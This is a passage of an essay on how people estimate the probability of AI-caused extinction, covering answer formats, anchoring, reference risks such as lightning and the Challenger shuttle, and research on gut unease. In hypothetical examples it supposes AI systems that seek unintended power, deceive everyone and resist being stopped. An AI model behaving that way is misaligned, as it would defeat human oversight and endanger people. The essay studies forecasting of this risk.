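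In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, readers disagreed about whether the change in answer format or the change in examples mattered more. One found that "0.1%" feels low while "1 in a thousand" feels high, and thought people see odds mostly for very rare events, such as winning the lottery. Another suspected that the examples mattered more and suggested an experiment. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning, and a second would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a death in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give lower estimates if the examples matter more, and the second group should if the format matters more.

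Other studies have changed the format without adding examples. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people read descriptions of five fictional patients and estimated each one's risk of dying if infected. Some answered as a percentage, some out of 100 and some out of 1,000. The average estimates differed between all three formats for every patient. Format had a substantial effect for the patient where it mattered most, accounting for about 14% of the variation. However, tiny probabilities are much harder to express out of 1,000 than as "1 in X".

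The same group gave medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million, though most people who say 2% would probably deny that they mean 1 in 30 million. The survey therefore shows that 2% was not a settled belief, but it doesn't show whether comparisons make people's estimates better or worse.

### When the comparison becomes an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen or heard. Someone who has just heard that a house sold for $900,000 will tend to guess a higher price for the next house than someone who heard $300,000, even if the first sale was in another city. A list of rare events could lower an estimate in the same way. Percentages may raise it, since they prompt people to think of numbers between 1 and 99.

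The institute tested for anchoring by removing the rarest events from its list and asking members of the public again. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people chose the lowest number left on the list. He isn't sure whether they are very bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk is very low.

If they meant "lower than anything you've shown me", their answers only rank the risks, and the researchers chose the number when they wrote the list. A forecaster who checks her estimate against lightning should therefore ask whether she would have reached the same answer with a different list. She could compare her estimate with a die, then a car accident, then lightning, and reverse the order on another day. If she gets 0.01% when she starts with lightning and 5% when she starts with the die, the starting point is anchoring her estimate.

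A reference number can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and suggested four possible answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. She guessed below 1 in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from a lightning strike is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that lightning deaths are rare these days and that sting allergies are probably a bit more common, so she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The real figure is around 1 in 50,000.

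She knew something about stings and allergies but not how to turn it into a number, and the lightning figure gave her a scale. It seems to have done more than anchor her, because her new answer was more than four times the reference, and her first guess was below every number Karger suggested. This was one person and one question, and Karger says he doesn't know whether such comparisons help on average.

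People can describe their estimates misleadingly when they have no familiar risk to compare them with. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. As he paraphrases it, she said she was an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave about 15%. That is only slightly less than the chance of rolling a six on a die. If somebody had pointed this out, she might have lowered her number or stopped calling it optimistic, and either change would have told listeners more about what she believed.

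The comparison with stings is much easier than the comparison with AI. With stings, Rodriguez could picture both risks as things that happen to individual people every year. Karger agrees that AI extinction has no base rate, meaning a frequency in past cases, and that the step from risks that have a base rate to risks that don't is hard to understand. He suggests studying questions in between, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past data still help there, but technology might change the answer.

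### Would experts' answers move as much?

The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, and the AI experts gave it 3%. The public's estimate of 2% falls between the two, and Karger briefly wondered whether the institute could have just asked random people on the internet. But if the experts' and superforecasters' answers also depended partly on how the question was asked, the gap between them may not mean much either.

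A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters than for the public. The employee's reasons were that most of the experts already had views about these risks and that superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but asked how much smaller, suggesting that a different method might still lower the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, even if both groups were affected far less than the public.

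In that example, the superforecasters' estimate would be about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' about 1 in 330,000. The experts would go from almost eight times as worried as the superforecasters to slightly less worried. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show that a modest difference in how the groups respond to a format could create or hide a disagreement about AI.

One argument on the employee's side is that superforecasters gave tiny numbers even when answering in percentages. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. But the public's median for 2030 was also small, at 0.001%, and its answer for 2100 was still unstable.

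Research on forensic clinicians is less reassuring. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* describes studies in which people judged the probability that a psychiatric patient would harm somebody. Their answers depended strongly on the response scale, even when the participants were forensic clinicians. In a mail survey of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, with 409 replies, clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale had more room for small ones. Teaching them how to make such judgements didn't remove the effect. These clinicians assess patients for a living, so expertise in a subject doesn't seem to be enough to stop the response scale from affecting someone's estimates.

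The same survey supports the reader who thought odds sound more alarming than percentages. Clinicians gave lower estimates on frequency scales, but they judged a patient more dangerous when a given likelihood came from a frequency scale. So the format that makes a forecaster choose a smaller number may also make that number feel bigger, and she could mistake that feeling for a sign that her estimate is too high.

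When Karger gave his interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the ten reference risks on superforecasters or experts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the main tournament results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. This suggests that the estimates are stable against other people's arguments, but participants could keep the same opinion and still give a very different number on a different form.

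### Asking only which is likelier

The answer format affects how large people judge risks to be much more than how they rank those risks. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked laypeople how deadly various causes of death are, using four mathematically equivalent answer formats. The estimates varied enormously between formats, but people ranked the causes in a similar order each time, and that order was fairly close to the one in public health statistics.

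This suggests that a forecaster should trust her sense that one risk is bigger than another more than her sense of how much bigger. Ranking risks can still narrow her estimate. Suppose Ben returns to his 10% for an AI takeover by 2100. He's sure a takeover is more likely than death by lightning, and after some thought he also puts it above the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. He thinks it's less likely than rolling a six, so his estimate should fall between 1% and 17%. He can't use these comparisons to choose between 10% and 12%, but he can use them to see how precise his belief is.

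The institute planned to test this method. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but overestimate them when asked to think about them. Asking forecasters about AI extinction may therefore inflate their estimates. One proposed solution was to name a risk, such as a lightning strike, and ask only whether the forecaster's estimate is higher or lower. The institute also wanted to find out whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true answer.

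A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested avoiding the lightning comparison. Forecasters would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This method is more abstract, but it doesn't depend on what they know about lightning. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics implies that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk. Many people who chose the two numbers separately would probably be surprised by that figure.

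In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described early results from a large experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. It asks people to estimate the chances of rare events with known frequencies, such as a falling fridge killing someone, so the researchers can score the answers. Some ways of asking produced more accurate estimates than others. But only a few hundred people had given forecasts so far, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. Even if it does, researchers will have to assume that the method that works best for these known risks also works best for AI.

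### The plane nobody would board

Hubinger made his estimate while publicly supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Arguments about AI most often use a plane crash as the familiar risk. Axios, for example, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Hardly anyone would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

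The comparison makes 10% easier to grasp and helps explain why people who believe the number want AI companies to slow down. But like the earlier remark about a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, it only tests whether the risk is acceptable. A passenger who refuses to board at 10% would also refuse at 1%, and almost certainly at 0.1%, so her refusal is no reason to prefer one of these estimates over the others.

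The comparison can even push the estimate in the wrong direction. Someone might think, "If the risk were really 10%, nobody would be allowed to build this, so it must be lower." That would be reasonable if governments reliably stopped projects that dangerous, as they ground unsafe planes. A passenger's confidence in aviation comes from decades of inspections and accident records, and she can't transfer it to an industry that doesn't have them.

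Converting the risk into a number of flights makes the gap in tolerance clearer. Price (2023) estimates in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. At that rate, a passenger would have to take roughly 290 flights a day for ten years to face a 10% risk of being in one. The figure is striking, but it isn't evidence that Hubinger is right.

To test the number, the forecaster has to compare probabilities without considering how acceptable the risks are. She could go back to choosing between gambles and ask whether she'd rather bet on a ten-sided die landing on one or on AI causing human extinction within ten years, assuming she could collect on either bet. If she prefers the die, her own estimate is below 10%. This comparison is less memorable than the plane, but her answer depends on what she believes about AI rather than on how much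 risk she'd accept on a flight.

### Why the comparison worked for the space shuttle

A familiar comparison can also expose a bad estimate, as it did after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. NASA's managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized this figure by pointing out that it implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

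Feynman added no information by restating 1 in 100,000 as one loss in 300 years of daily launches, since 100,000 days is 274 years, which he rounded up. But it's hard to have an opinion about "1 in 100,000", whereas anyone who knows about rockets can judge the claim that one could launch every day for three centuries with a single loss. Engineers had records showing that rockets failed far more often than that. When Feynman asked NASA's own engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

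The loss of Challenger then tested the two estimates directly. If the engineers were right, a loss on any given launch was a thousand times as probable as if the managers were right, while a success was only about 1% less probable. A single loss is therefore stronger evidence for the engineers' estimate than dozens of successful launches are for the managers'. An estimate of the risk of AI extinction can't be publicly tested in this way.

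Suppose a reader applies Feynman's method to the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million. The estimate implies that if 30 million civilizations like ours developed AI until 2100, AI would wipe out only one of them. That sounds wildly overconfident to her, but she has never seen even one other civilization try, so she may just be suspicious of very small numbers in general. This suspicion is often sensible, but she would be equally suspicious of a good estimate of the risk that a teapot wipes out humanity.

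Price, a philosopher, uses Challenger to make a different argument about AI. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the shuttle's booster seals, had warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. Price thinks people who dismiss warnings about AI are making a similar mistake, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He suggests aviation's rate of one accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on how much risk to our species from AI is acceptable.

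Like the plane comparison, this is an argument about what risk to accept. It also leaves unclear whether 1 in 10 million is the limit for each year or for the whole period to 2100. A yearly limit would allow a total risk of about 1 in 130,000 by 2100, roughly seventy-five times more than a limit for the whole period. The public survey shows how much the conclusion depends on the estimate people start with. A 2% risk is 200,000 times Price's figure, but 1 in 30 million is a third of it. The same people could therefore conclude that AI is intolerably dangerous or that it is safer than he demands, depending on which questionnaire they had just filled in.

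Price considers the objection that the shuttle engineers had probabilities based on evidence and AI forecasters don't. He replies that this is a difference of degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and risk managers often have to get their probabilities from experts' rough judgements. He's right that a lack of statistics doesn't excuse anyone from deciding what to do. But the difference is very large when the aim is to check a number, because the engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on it.

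One response is to look for the nearest thing to a failure record. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects sets of past events that an AI takeover or extinction might plausibly belong to, and uses them to estimate a starting probability. Unlike lightning, which only supplies a scale, these events are evidence about AI only if they resemble it in the ways that matter. Choosing and interpreting them takes many judgement calls, and Freitas Groff encourages readers to adjust the results by intuition. Readers who do so can't also use the results as an independent check on their intuition.

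Feynman's method is more promising for a single step of an estimate, where records do exist. Maria could keep her lunchtime answer of 3% only by believing that people would stop dangerous AI systems more than nine times in ten. She could look at a hundred occasions when a company discovered a serious danger in a profitable product, and count how often somebody dealt with it before it did great harm. If they did so in sixty cases, she would need a reason to expect a better record with AI, such as people being more careful when everyone's life is at stake. She might have such a reason, but she would know what she was claiming and could ask people who have worked in those companies whether they believe it.

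## Finding out what discomfort with a number is about

Comparing an estimate of AI risk to a plane crash can make people very uncomfortable, but that doesn't show whether the estimate is wrong. The same is true when someone simply dislikes a number they have calculated.

Nadia works on language models at an AI company. She thinks there's a 70% chance that by 2070 somebody will build AI systems able to overpower humanity. She thinks that if that happens, there's a 40% chance that some of them will seek power nobody meant them to have, and if they do, a 50% chance that people will fail to stop them. She multiplies the three and gets 14%. She dislikes this number so much that she wants to write 3% instead.

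She may not believe one of her inputs. She may know something she forgot when she chose them, such as how quickly her own company shuts down a system that misbehaves. The outcome may horrify her, or seem so strange that any probability above 1% sounds silly. She may be worried about how her manager would react if the number got out. She might feel that she had to resign if she believed 14%, which would be hard because she has a mortgage. Or she may think that nobody could know the probability to the nearest percentage point.

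If a forecaster is uncomfortable with her estimate because she doesn't believe an input or forgot some evidence, she has reason to change it. If the number is falsely precise, she has reason to give a range, such as 5% to 30%, but not to pick a lower number. Her horror at the prospect of an AI takeover, or worry about her manager or mortgage, isn't evidence about whether a takeover will happen, though it could still affect what she writes down. Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, group loyalty and status do more to stop people changing their minds about AI risk than respect for their own earlier estimates does.

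### Changing one thing at a time

Nadia can try to separate these sources by changing one feature of the estimate and noticing whether her discomfort changes too.

She starts by restating 14% as an 86% chance that there will be no takeover by 2070. If 14% is too high, 86% must be too low. If 86% had sounded about right to her, or even a little optimistic, her dislike of 14% would have come from the wording, and she would have had no reason to move the number in either direction. But she thinks the chance of avoiding a takeover is surely better than 86%, so the new wording hasn't changed her reaction. Her reaction still may not be about probability, because an 86% chance of keeping control of the world is horrifying too.

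Next, she keeps the structure of the estimate but imagines a harmless outcome, in which the systems take over exactly as before but hand everything back after one afternoon and never do it again. Nobody knows in advance that it will end this way, so people try just as hard to stop them. All three of her inputs still apply, and the chance of this harmless takeover is still 14%. Most of her discomfort disappears, which means that part came from how bad the original outcome is or from what she'd have to do about it. But 14% still seems too high to her, and she would have guessed about 8%. Her remaining discomfort could come from doubt about an input or from the strangeness of the scenario, since the harmless takeover is just as strange as the catastrophic one.

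She then keeps the probability the same and changes the stakes. She imagines a wheel with seven equal slots, one of them red, which gives red a 14% chance. If she loses five dollars on red, she doesn't care. If she loses her home, she feels sick. If red kills everyone, she can't bear to think about anybody spinning the wheel, yet she has no urge to say that the chance of red is really 3%. She now knows what horror feels like when she doesn't doubt the probability. If her reaction to the AI estimate felt the same, she should leave the estimate alone. But the AI estimate also makes her think "that can't be right", which she never thinks about the wheel.

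Finally, she asks which input she would change. She would keep the 70% and the 40% but lower the 50% to 30%, because she has twice seen engineers at her company shut down a misbehaving system within an hour. That would make the total 8.4%, close to her guess for the harmless afternoon. Then she remembers that her last step is about systems able to overpower humanity, and the ones she saw had trouble booking a flight. She settles on 40%, which makes her estimate 11%. Her discomfort was mostly horror, though it also pointed to a real gap in her reasoning, and it didn't support her original wish to write 3%.

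If she hadn't been able to name an input she doubted, she might have been tempted to lower each one a little. Lowering them to 42%, 24% and 30% gives an estimate of 3%. No single cut looks outrageous, but together they divide her estimate by almost five, and she would have no reason for any of them.

Her three steps describe one route to a takeover, and other routes can only add to the total. So if she thinks 14% is too high, she must think at least one of the three inputs is too high, which is another reason to insist that she name one. If she thinks 14% is too low, her inputs may be fine, and the missing probability may come from a route she left out.

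Similar changes can test the remaining sources. To see whether she's worried about her manager, she can write her estimate on paper and burn it. To see whether she's worried about resigning, she can imagine that she left the company last year. If "about one in seven, give or take a lot" bothers her much less than "14%", she probably disliked the precision. To see whether the event's strangeness bothers her, she can describe the same event in duller words, as companies and governments giving important jobs to software they later can't switch off.

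She knows what each test is for, though, so she could talk herself into the result she wants. People's unease also may not respond to mistakes.

### When unease is a sign of a mistake

The best evidence that it does comes from research on conflict detection, which tests whether people notice when an intuitive answer conflicts with a principle of logic or probability. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) used problems like this one in *Biased but in Doubt*. A sample contains 995 women and 5 men. A psychologist picks Jo from the sample at random. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to drink beer and listen to loud music with friends. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman?

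Most people say a man. But the sample has 199 women for every man, and the description isn't nearly strong enough to outweigh that. In an earlier study by De Neys and a colleague, people thought aloud while solving such problems. Those who answered incorrectly hardly ever mentioned the numbers of men and women, and seemed to have no idea that anything was wrong.

In the 2011 experiment, 247 students in Belgium each solved six problems and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In half the problems, the researchers switched the group sizes so that the description and the numbers pointed to the same answer. The students got 95% of these right, but only 20% of those where the two conflicted. Their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was just as large when the researchers counted only wrong answers.

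In a second experiment, 147 students took a test of the conjunction fallacy. They read about Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and lifeless, and chose whether it was more likely that he plays in a rock band, or that he is an accountant and plays in a rock band. About three-quarters chose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. Their confidence was again about 10% lower than on a version without the conflict.

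Students might have noticed the trick after seeing several similar problems, so the researchers also compared only the first problem that each student solved. The drop was still clear for problems like Jo's, but weaker for problems like Bill's, where it wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. They also tested 235 schoolchildren and found a 10% drop among those aged about 16 but only 4% among those aged about 13, which suggests that people learn to feel this doubt as they grow up.

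People can therefore feel less sure of a wrong answer without being able to say why. Janssen, Velinga and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing biased reasoning*, found the same signal in people judging other people's decisions. Judging someone else's decision is closer to the position of a reader who feels that something is off about Carlsmith's estimate.

The students' quick intuition gave the wrong answer, and their knowledge of probability presumably made them doubt it. Nadia, however, calculated her answer, and her intuition makes her doubt it. The experiments show that people can sense a conflict between intuition and reasoning, but they don't show that people should trust the intuition, which was usually wrong in these problems.

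People also feel this doubt when they have made no mistake. In *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, Ferreira, Soro and colleagues (2022) changed the problems so that the group sizes no longer mattered. For example, people read that the psychologists had interviewed only five politicians and five nannies, whatever the make-up of the whole group. It was now sensible to follow the description, since it was the only useful evidence. But people who followed it were less confident when the irrelevant group sizes pointed the other way, averaging 6.23 out of 9 compared with 6.74 when the two agreed. In the ordinary problems, where following the description was a mistake, confidence fell from 6.88 to 5.78.

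The doubt was about twice as large when it was justified, so it is some evidence of a mistake. How much evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reaction is if the number is wrong than if it's right. Ferreira and colleagues found that the unjustified doubt disappeared when people read the sentence about the interviews last. As an easy precaution, Nadia might therefore reread her reasons for each input just before she checks her gut reaction.

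People can also feel fine about a wrong answer. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) used trick questions. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. In two studies with a total of about 150 students, people were roughly as confident in their wrong answers to the trick questions as in their correct answers to general knowledge questions. They were still more confident when they got the trick questions right, so their confidence gave some warning of error. But if a p(doom) provokes no discomfort, that is only weak reassurance.

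Psychologists still disagree about how widespread conflict detection is. In *Conflict detection in dual-process theory*, Pennycook (2011) varied the group sizes over five experiments and found that people slowed down on conflict problems only because the numbers were extreme, like 995 to 5. He concluded that people are worse at noticing their own bias than De Neys and colleagues had claimed. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* later found slower answers and lower confidence on conflict problems with less extreme numbers too. Kosourikhina and Handley report in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* that the effect is less reliable with logical arguments, and that some studies have found it in reverse.

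*Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) has the most discouraging result for AI forecasters. As the problems became more complex, a smaller proportion of people showed signs of noticing a conflict, and there was little evidence that the same people noticed it across different kinds of problems. An estimate of AI risk is much more complicated than the question about Jo, so Nadia can't assume she'd feel uneasy if she had made a mistake, even if her unease has been useful with simpler questions.

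### When unease follows what people like and dread

Unease can also come from how people feel about the subject. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tried to explain why people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has few benefits, and vice versa. It would be odd if real technologies followed this pattern, since useful ones can be dangerous or safe, but people rarely put up with one that is both dangerous and useless. They proposed that people judge both risk and benefit by consulting their overall feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

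Two experiments supported the idea. In one, people's ratings of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed when they had to answer quickly. In the other, giving people information about only one of the two also changed their ratings of the other. For example, people who read that nuclear power was more useful than they'd thought rated it as safer, though they'd learned nothing about its safety.

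In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text stressing that either the risks or the benefits were high or low, then rated both again. The opposition between risk and benefit held up well overall, except that reading about low benefits didn't change how risky people thought the technologies were.

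The replication doesn't show that feelings cause the effect, as Efendic and colleagues point out. People might instead infer that a very useful technology must have attracted many careful engineers and is therefore safer. Either way, the effect is a problem for anyone estimating AI risk. Suppose Nadia reads that an AI system has designed a drug for a common cancer, and 14% suddenly seems much too high. The news is evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable, which if anything supports her 70%. Unless the article also contained a reason to expect such systems to be easier to control, she should ignore the change in how 14% feels.

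If she dreads the outcome, her feeling may also barely respond to the probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee showed this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they'd pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. These were the typical (median) answers:

| What people paid to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
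|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid eighteen times as much to avoid a nearly certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a nearly certain shock as an unlikely one. Once they had pictured the shock, its probability hardly mattered to them. If dread of an AI catastrophe works like this, Nadia would feel about as bad at 3% as at 14%, so she couldn't use the feeling to choose between them. She can check by imagining that she had originally calculated 3%. If she would have hated that number too, and wanted to write 0.5%, her discomfort isn't measuring probability.

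Emotion may not explain these results. In another experiment in the same paper, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2 (2018), a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated published experiments, tested this choice on thousands of people and didn't find the switch. *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) offers a different explanation for results like the one with the shock. An amount of money is easy to multiply by a probability, and people are less sensitive to probability when they value objects, even ordinary ones that stir no strong feelings. Forecasters have the same problem under either explanation, because human extinction doesn't come with a price they can multiply by its probability.

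### Strangeness pulls the other way

The strangeness of an AI takeover can make an estimate of its risk too low, even though dread of the outcome may push the estimate up. Yudkowsky calls the habit of treating whatever is very unlike past experience as impossible the "absurdity heuristic". The habit is useful because it lets people dismiss a great deal of nonsense without investigating it. He thinks it works badly for the future, which tends to look absurd in advance. In 1900, most people would have found it absurd that one bomb could destroy a whole city, but it happened in 1945.

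When Carlsmith first worked on AI risk, he could picture a nuclear war or a plague, but when he tried to picture AI killing people, he could only think of tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. He asked somebody at the Future of Humanity Institute how he was supposed to imagine it, and they said "whirling knives". It's hard to give a 10% probability to an AI takeover when that's how you picture it, even if you know that one silly detail doesn't rule a takeover out.

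He also noticed that he'd been making the future stranger than it needed to be. He had spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and believed that AI would keep improving, yet it hadn't occurred to him that he would one day talk to a much smarter machine. He seems to have assumed that the real future couldn't resemble science fiction, so he pictured nothing at all. When he did talk to such a machine, it felt obvious. A forecaster who finds a scenario absurd can therefore ask whether it includes anything she doesn't already expect. If she expects each part and only the combination seems silly, she should multiply the probabilities of the parts and trust the result more than her feeling that the scenario is silly.

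Some suspicion of strange claims is reasonable, because most of them turn out to be false. Nadia might defend a lower number by pointing out that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Unlike the bare feeling that takeovers only happen in films, this is an argument she can examine, by asking how many of those predictions had reasons like hers.

Dread and strangeness can also hide each other. Yudkowsky has said that people who would be horrified to hear that a child has cancer can discuss human extinction calmly, as if it belonged in myths and novels. Someone who feels nothing when she reads "14%" may have no objection to the number, or the outcome may be too strange for her to feel dread.

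### Tiny probabilities and bad days

Even after all these tests, a forecaster can take her own reactions too seriously. Carlsmith illustrates this with a dialogue in which somebody demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato, meaning an ordinary potato that gets inaugurated. The other person reluctantly says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that the new probability is ten billion times the old one, that someone who believed the old one should have been almost certain of never moving that far, and asks whether there has been some astonishing news about potatoes.

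The person had no settled belief about potatoes that could distinguish 10⁻⁵⁰ from 10⁻⁴⁰, so the contradiction is only between two answers given under pressure. If somebody puts AI extinction at one in 30 million and then feels uncomfortable, they may also lack a belief that precise. They'd do better to say "extremely unlikely", or to give a range covering several powers of ten, than to search for a wrong input. Carlsmith doesn't think this excuses people from discussing AI risk in numbers, because he thinks debates about its rough probability are very different from debates about potatoes. Nadia, for example, can tell 14% from 3% and give reasons for preferring one.

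He also cautions that worry changes from day to day. On some days he can't see how AI could possibly go well. On others, he tries to remember the argument, and it sounds like a rather specific story in which all the AI systems that matter have long-term goals, deceive everyone, and then rise up together. He knows other people whose worry swings the same way. If each reaction were a careful judgment of all the evidence, these swings would be alarming, and someone who expected to be above 50% on many future days couldn't reasonably say 1% today.

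Katja Grace suggested another explanation: people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts of it come to mind at different times. Suppose Nadia starts from odds of one to six, or 14%, and knows six further considerations. Three would each double the odds of a takeover, and three would each halve them. With all six in mind, they cancel out and she stays at 14%. But if she can think about only two at a time, and chance determines which two, her estimate could fall anywhere from 4% to 40%.

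| What she has in mind | How often | Odds | Her estimate that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasons for worry | 1 day in 5 | 4 to 6 | 40% |
| One of each | 3 days in 5 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Two reasons for comfort | 1 day in 5 | 1 to 24 | 4% |

Her estimate moves between 4% and 40% even when she has learned nothing new. On a day when it is 4%, her calculated 14% would feel far too high, and she might still think so after running all four tests. On a day when it is 40%, she could run the same tests and become convinced that 14% is far too low.

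Grace's suggestion may not fully explain the swings, since tiredness and mood could cause them too. But Nadia can act on it by repeating the tests on several days and writing down which considerations she was thinking about each time. If 14% seems too high only on days when she's been thinking about engineers shutting down a misbehaving system, she shouldn't lower her last input again, because she already lowered it to 40% to account for that evidence.

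## How far a reaction should move the number

Suppose 14% still seems too high to Nadia after a week of tests. How far she should lower it depends on whether she would have felt the same way about a correct number. A reaction is evidence that a number is wrong only if the reaction is more likely when the number is wrong than when it's right.

Omar has the opposite problem. He multiplies the probabilities of the steps in his argument, gets a 5% chance of an AI takeover by 2070, and feels that this is far too low. He tends to forget things when he makes lists, so he already thought there was a 30% chance that his number would be far too low. He expects 60% of numbers that are far too low to make him feel this way, but also 40% of numbers that aren't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Odds of 30 to 70 become 45 to 70, so the feeling raises the chance that his number is far too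 low from 30% to 39%.

If he felt uneasy about 60% of the numbers in each group, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the chance would stay at 30% no matter how strong the feeling was.

A weak reaction can be better evidence than a strong one. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes a hypothetical meteorologist who always announces a 60% chance of rain before a wet day and a 40% chance before a dry one. He never sounds confident, but anybody who knows his habits can be certain of rain when he says 60%. Similarly, a faint doubt that Omar feels only about bad estimates would be better evidence than a dread he feels about every estimate.

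Omar could try to measure his likelihood ratio. A friend could prepare forty estimates of other risks, leaving an important cause out of half of them, and Omar could mark the ones that feel too low. If he marked 12 of the 20 faulty estimates and 8 of the 20 sound ones, he'd have his 60% and 40%. But he could easily get that result by luck if his true ratio were 1. Floods and factory fires also don't frighten him the way an AI takeover does, so his ratio for AI could be different.

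### Allowing for a flawed argument

A 39% chance that Omar's number is far too low doesn't tell him what the number should be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument about it is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is unsound.

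Omar's 5% is P(X|A). Suppose he worries only that he left out something important, and he'd put the risk at 20% if he had. With a 30% chance of such a flaw, his overall estimate should be 9.5% (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If his gut feeling raises that chance to 39%, the estimate should be 10.9%. So the feeling adds only 1.4 points. The other 4.5 points come from the 30% chance of a flaw that he had already accepted, so 5% wasn't his overall estimate even before the feeling.

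Ord and colleagues are mainly interested in arguments that a disaster is almost impossible. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. They assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the same figures that annoyed Yudkowsky in the talk about the Large Hadron Collider. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

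They have some evidence for the first figure. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff, who know a mistake could kill someone, still get the dose wrong about 1% or 2% of the time. The second figure has no such support, so Yudkowsky's complaint about invented numbers still applies to it.

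"Probing the Improbable" also suggests splitting the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Omar's theory is that capable AI systems may pursue goals nobody gave them, his model is his list of steps, and his calculation is the multiplication. If he gives these 90%, 80% and 99%, the chance that all three hold is 71%, close to the 70% he started with. He can check the multiplication with a calculator, so his unease is more useful as a reason to doubt the theory or the list.

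An argument can't fully account for its own possible flaws, because that would take another argument about the first one. Omar's list has no step for "I forgot something", and if he added one, he could still choose the wrong probability for it. So unease bears on P(A), because it is a reaction to the whole argument and may come from experience with other arguments that looked just as good and failed.

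Ord and colleagues warn that their correction makes little difference when the original estimate is moderately high, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. But a change that small assumes the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. A 30% chance of a serious flaw isn't unreasonable for an argument about AI in 2070, and allowing for it nearly doubled Omar's estimate.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher, but an alternative to 5% could easily be higher or lower. If Omar would put the risk at 1% without his argument, a 39% chance that the argument is flawed would lower his estimate from 5% to 3.4%. And if his estimate without the argument comes only from his gut, he is using the same feeling twice, first to doubt the argument and then to replace it.

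### Combining two estimates that disagree

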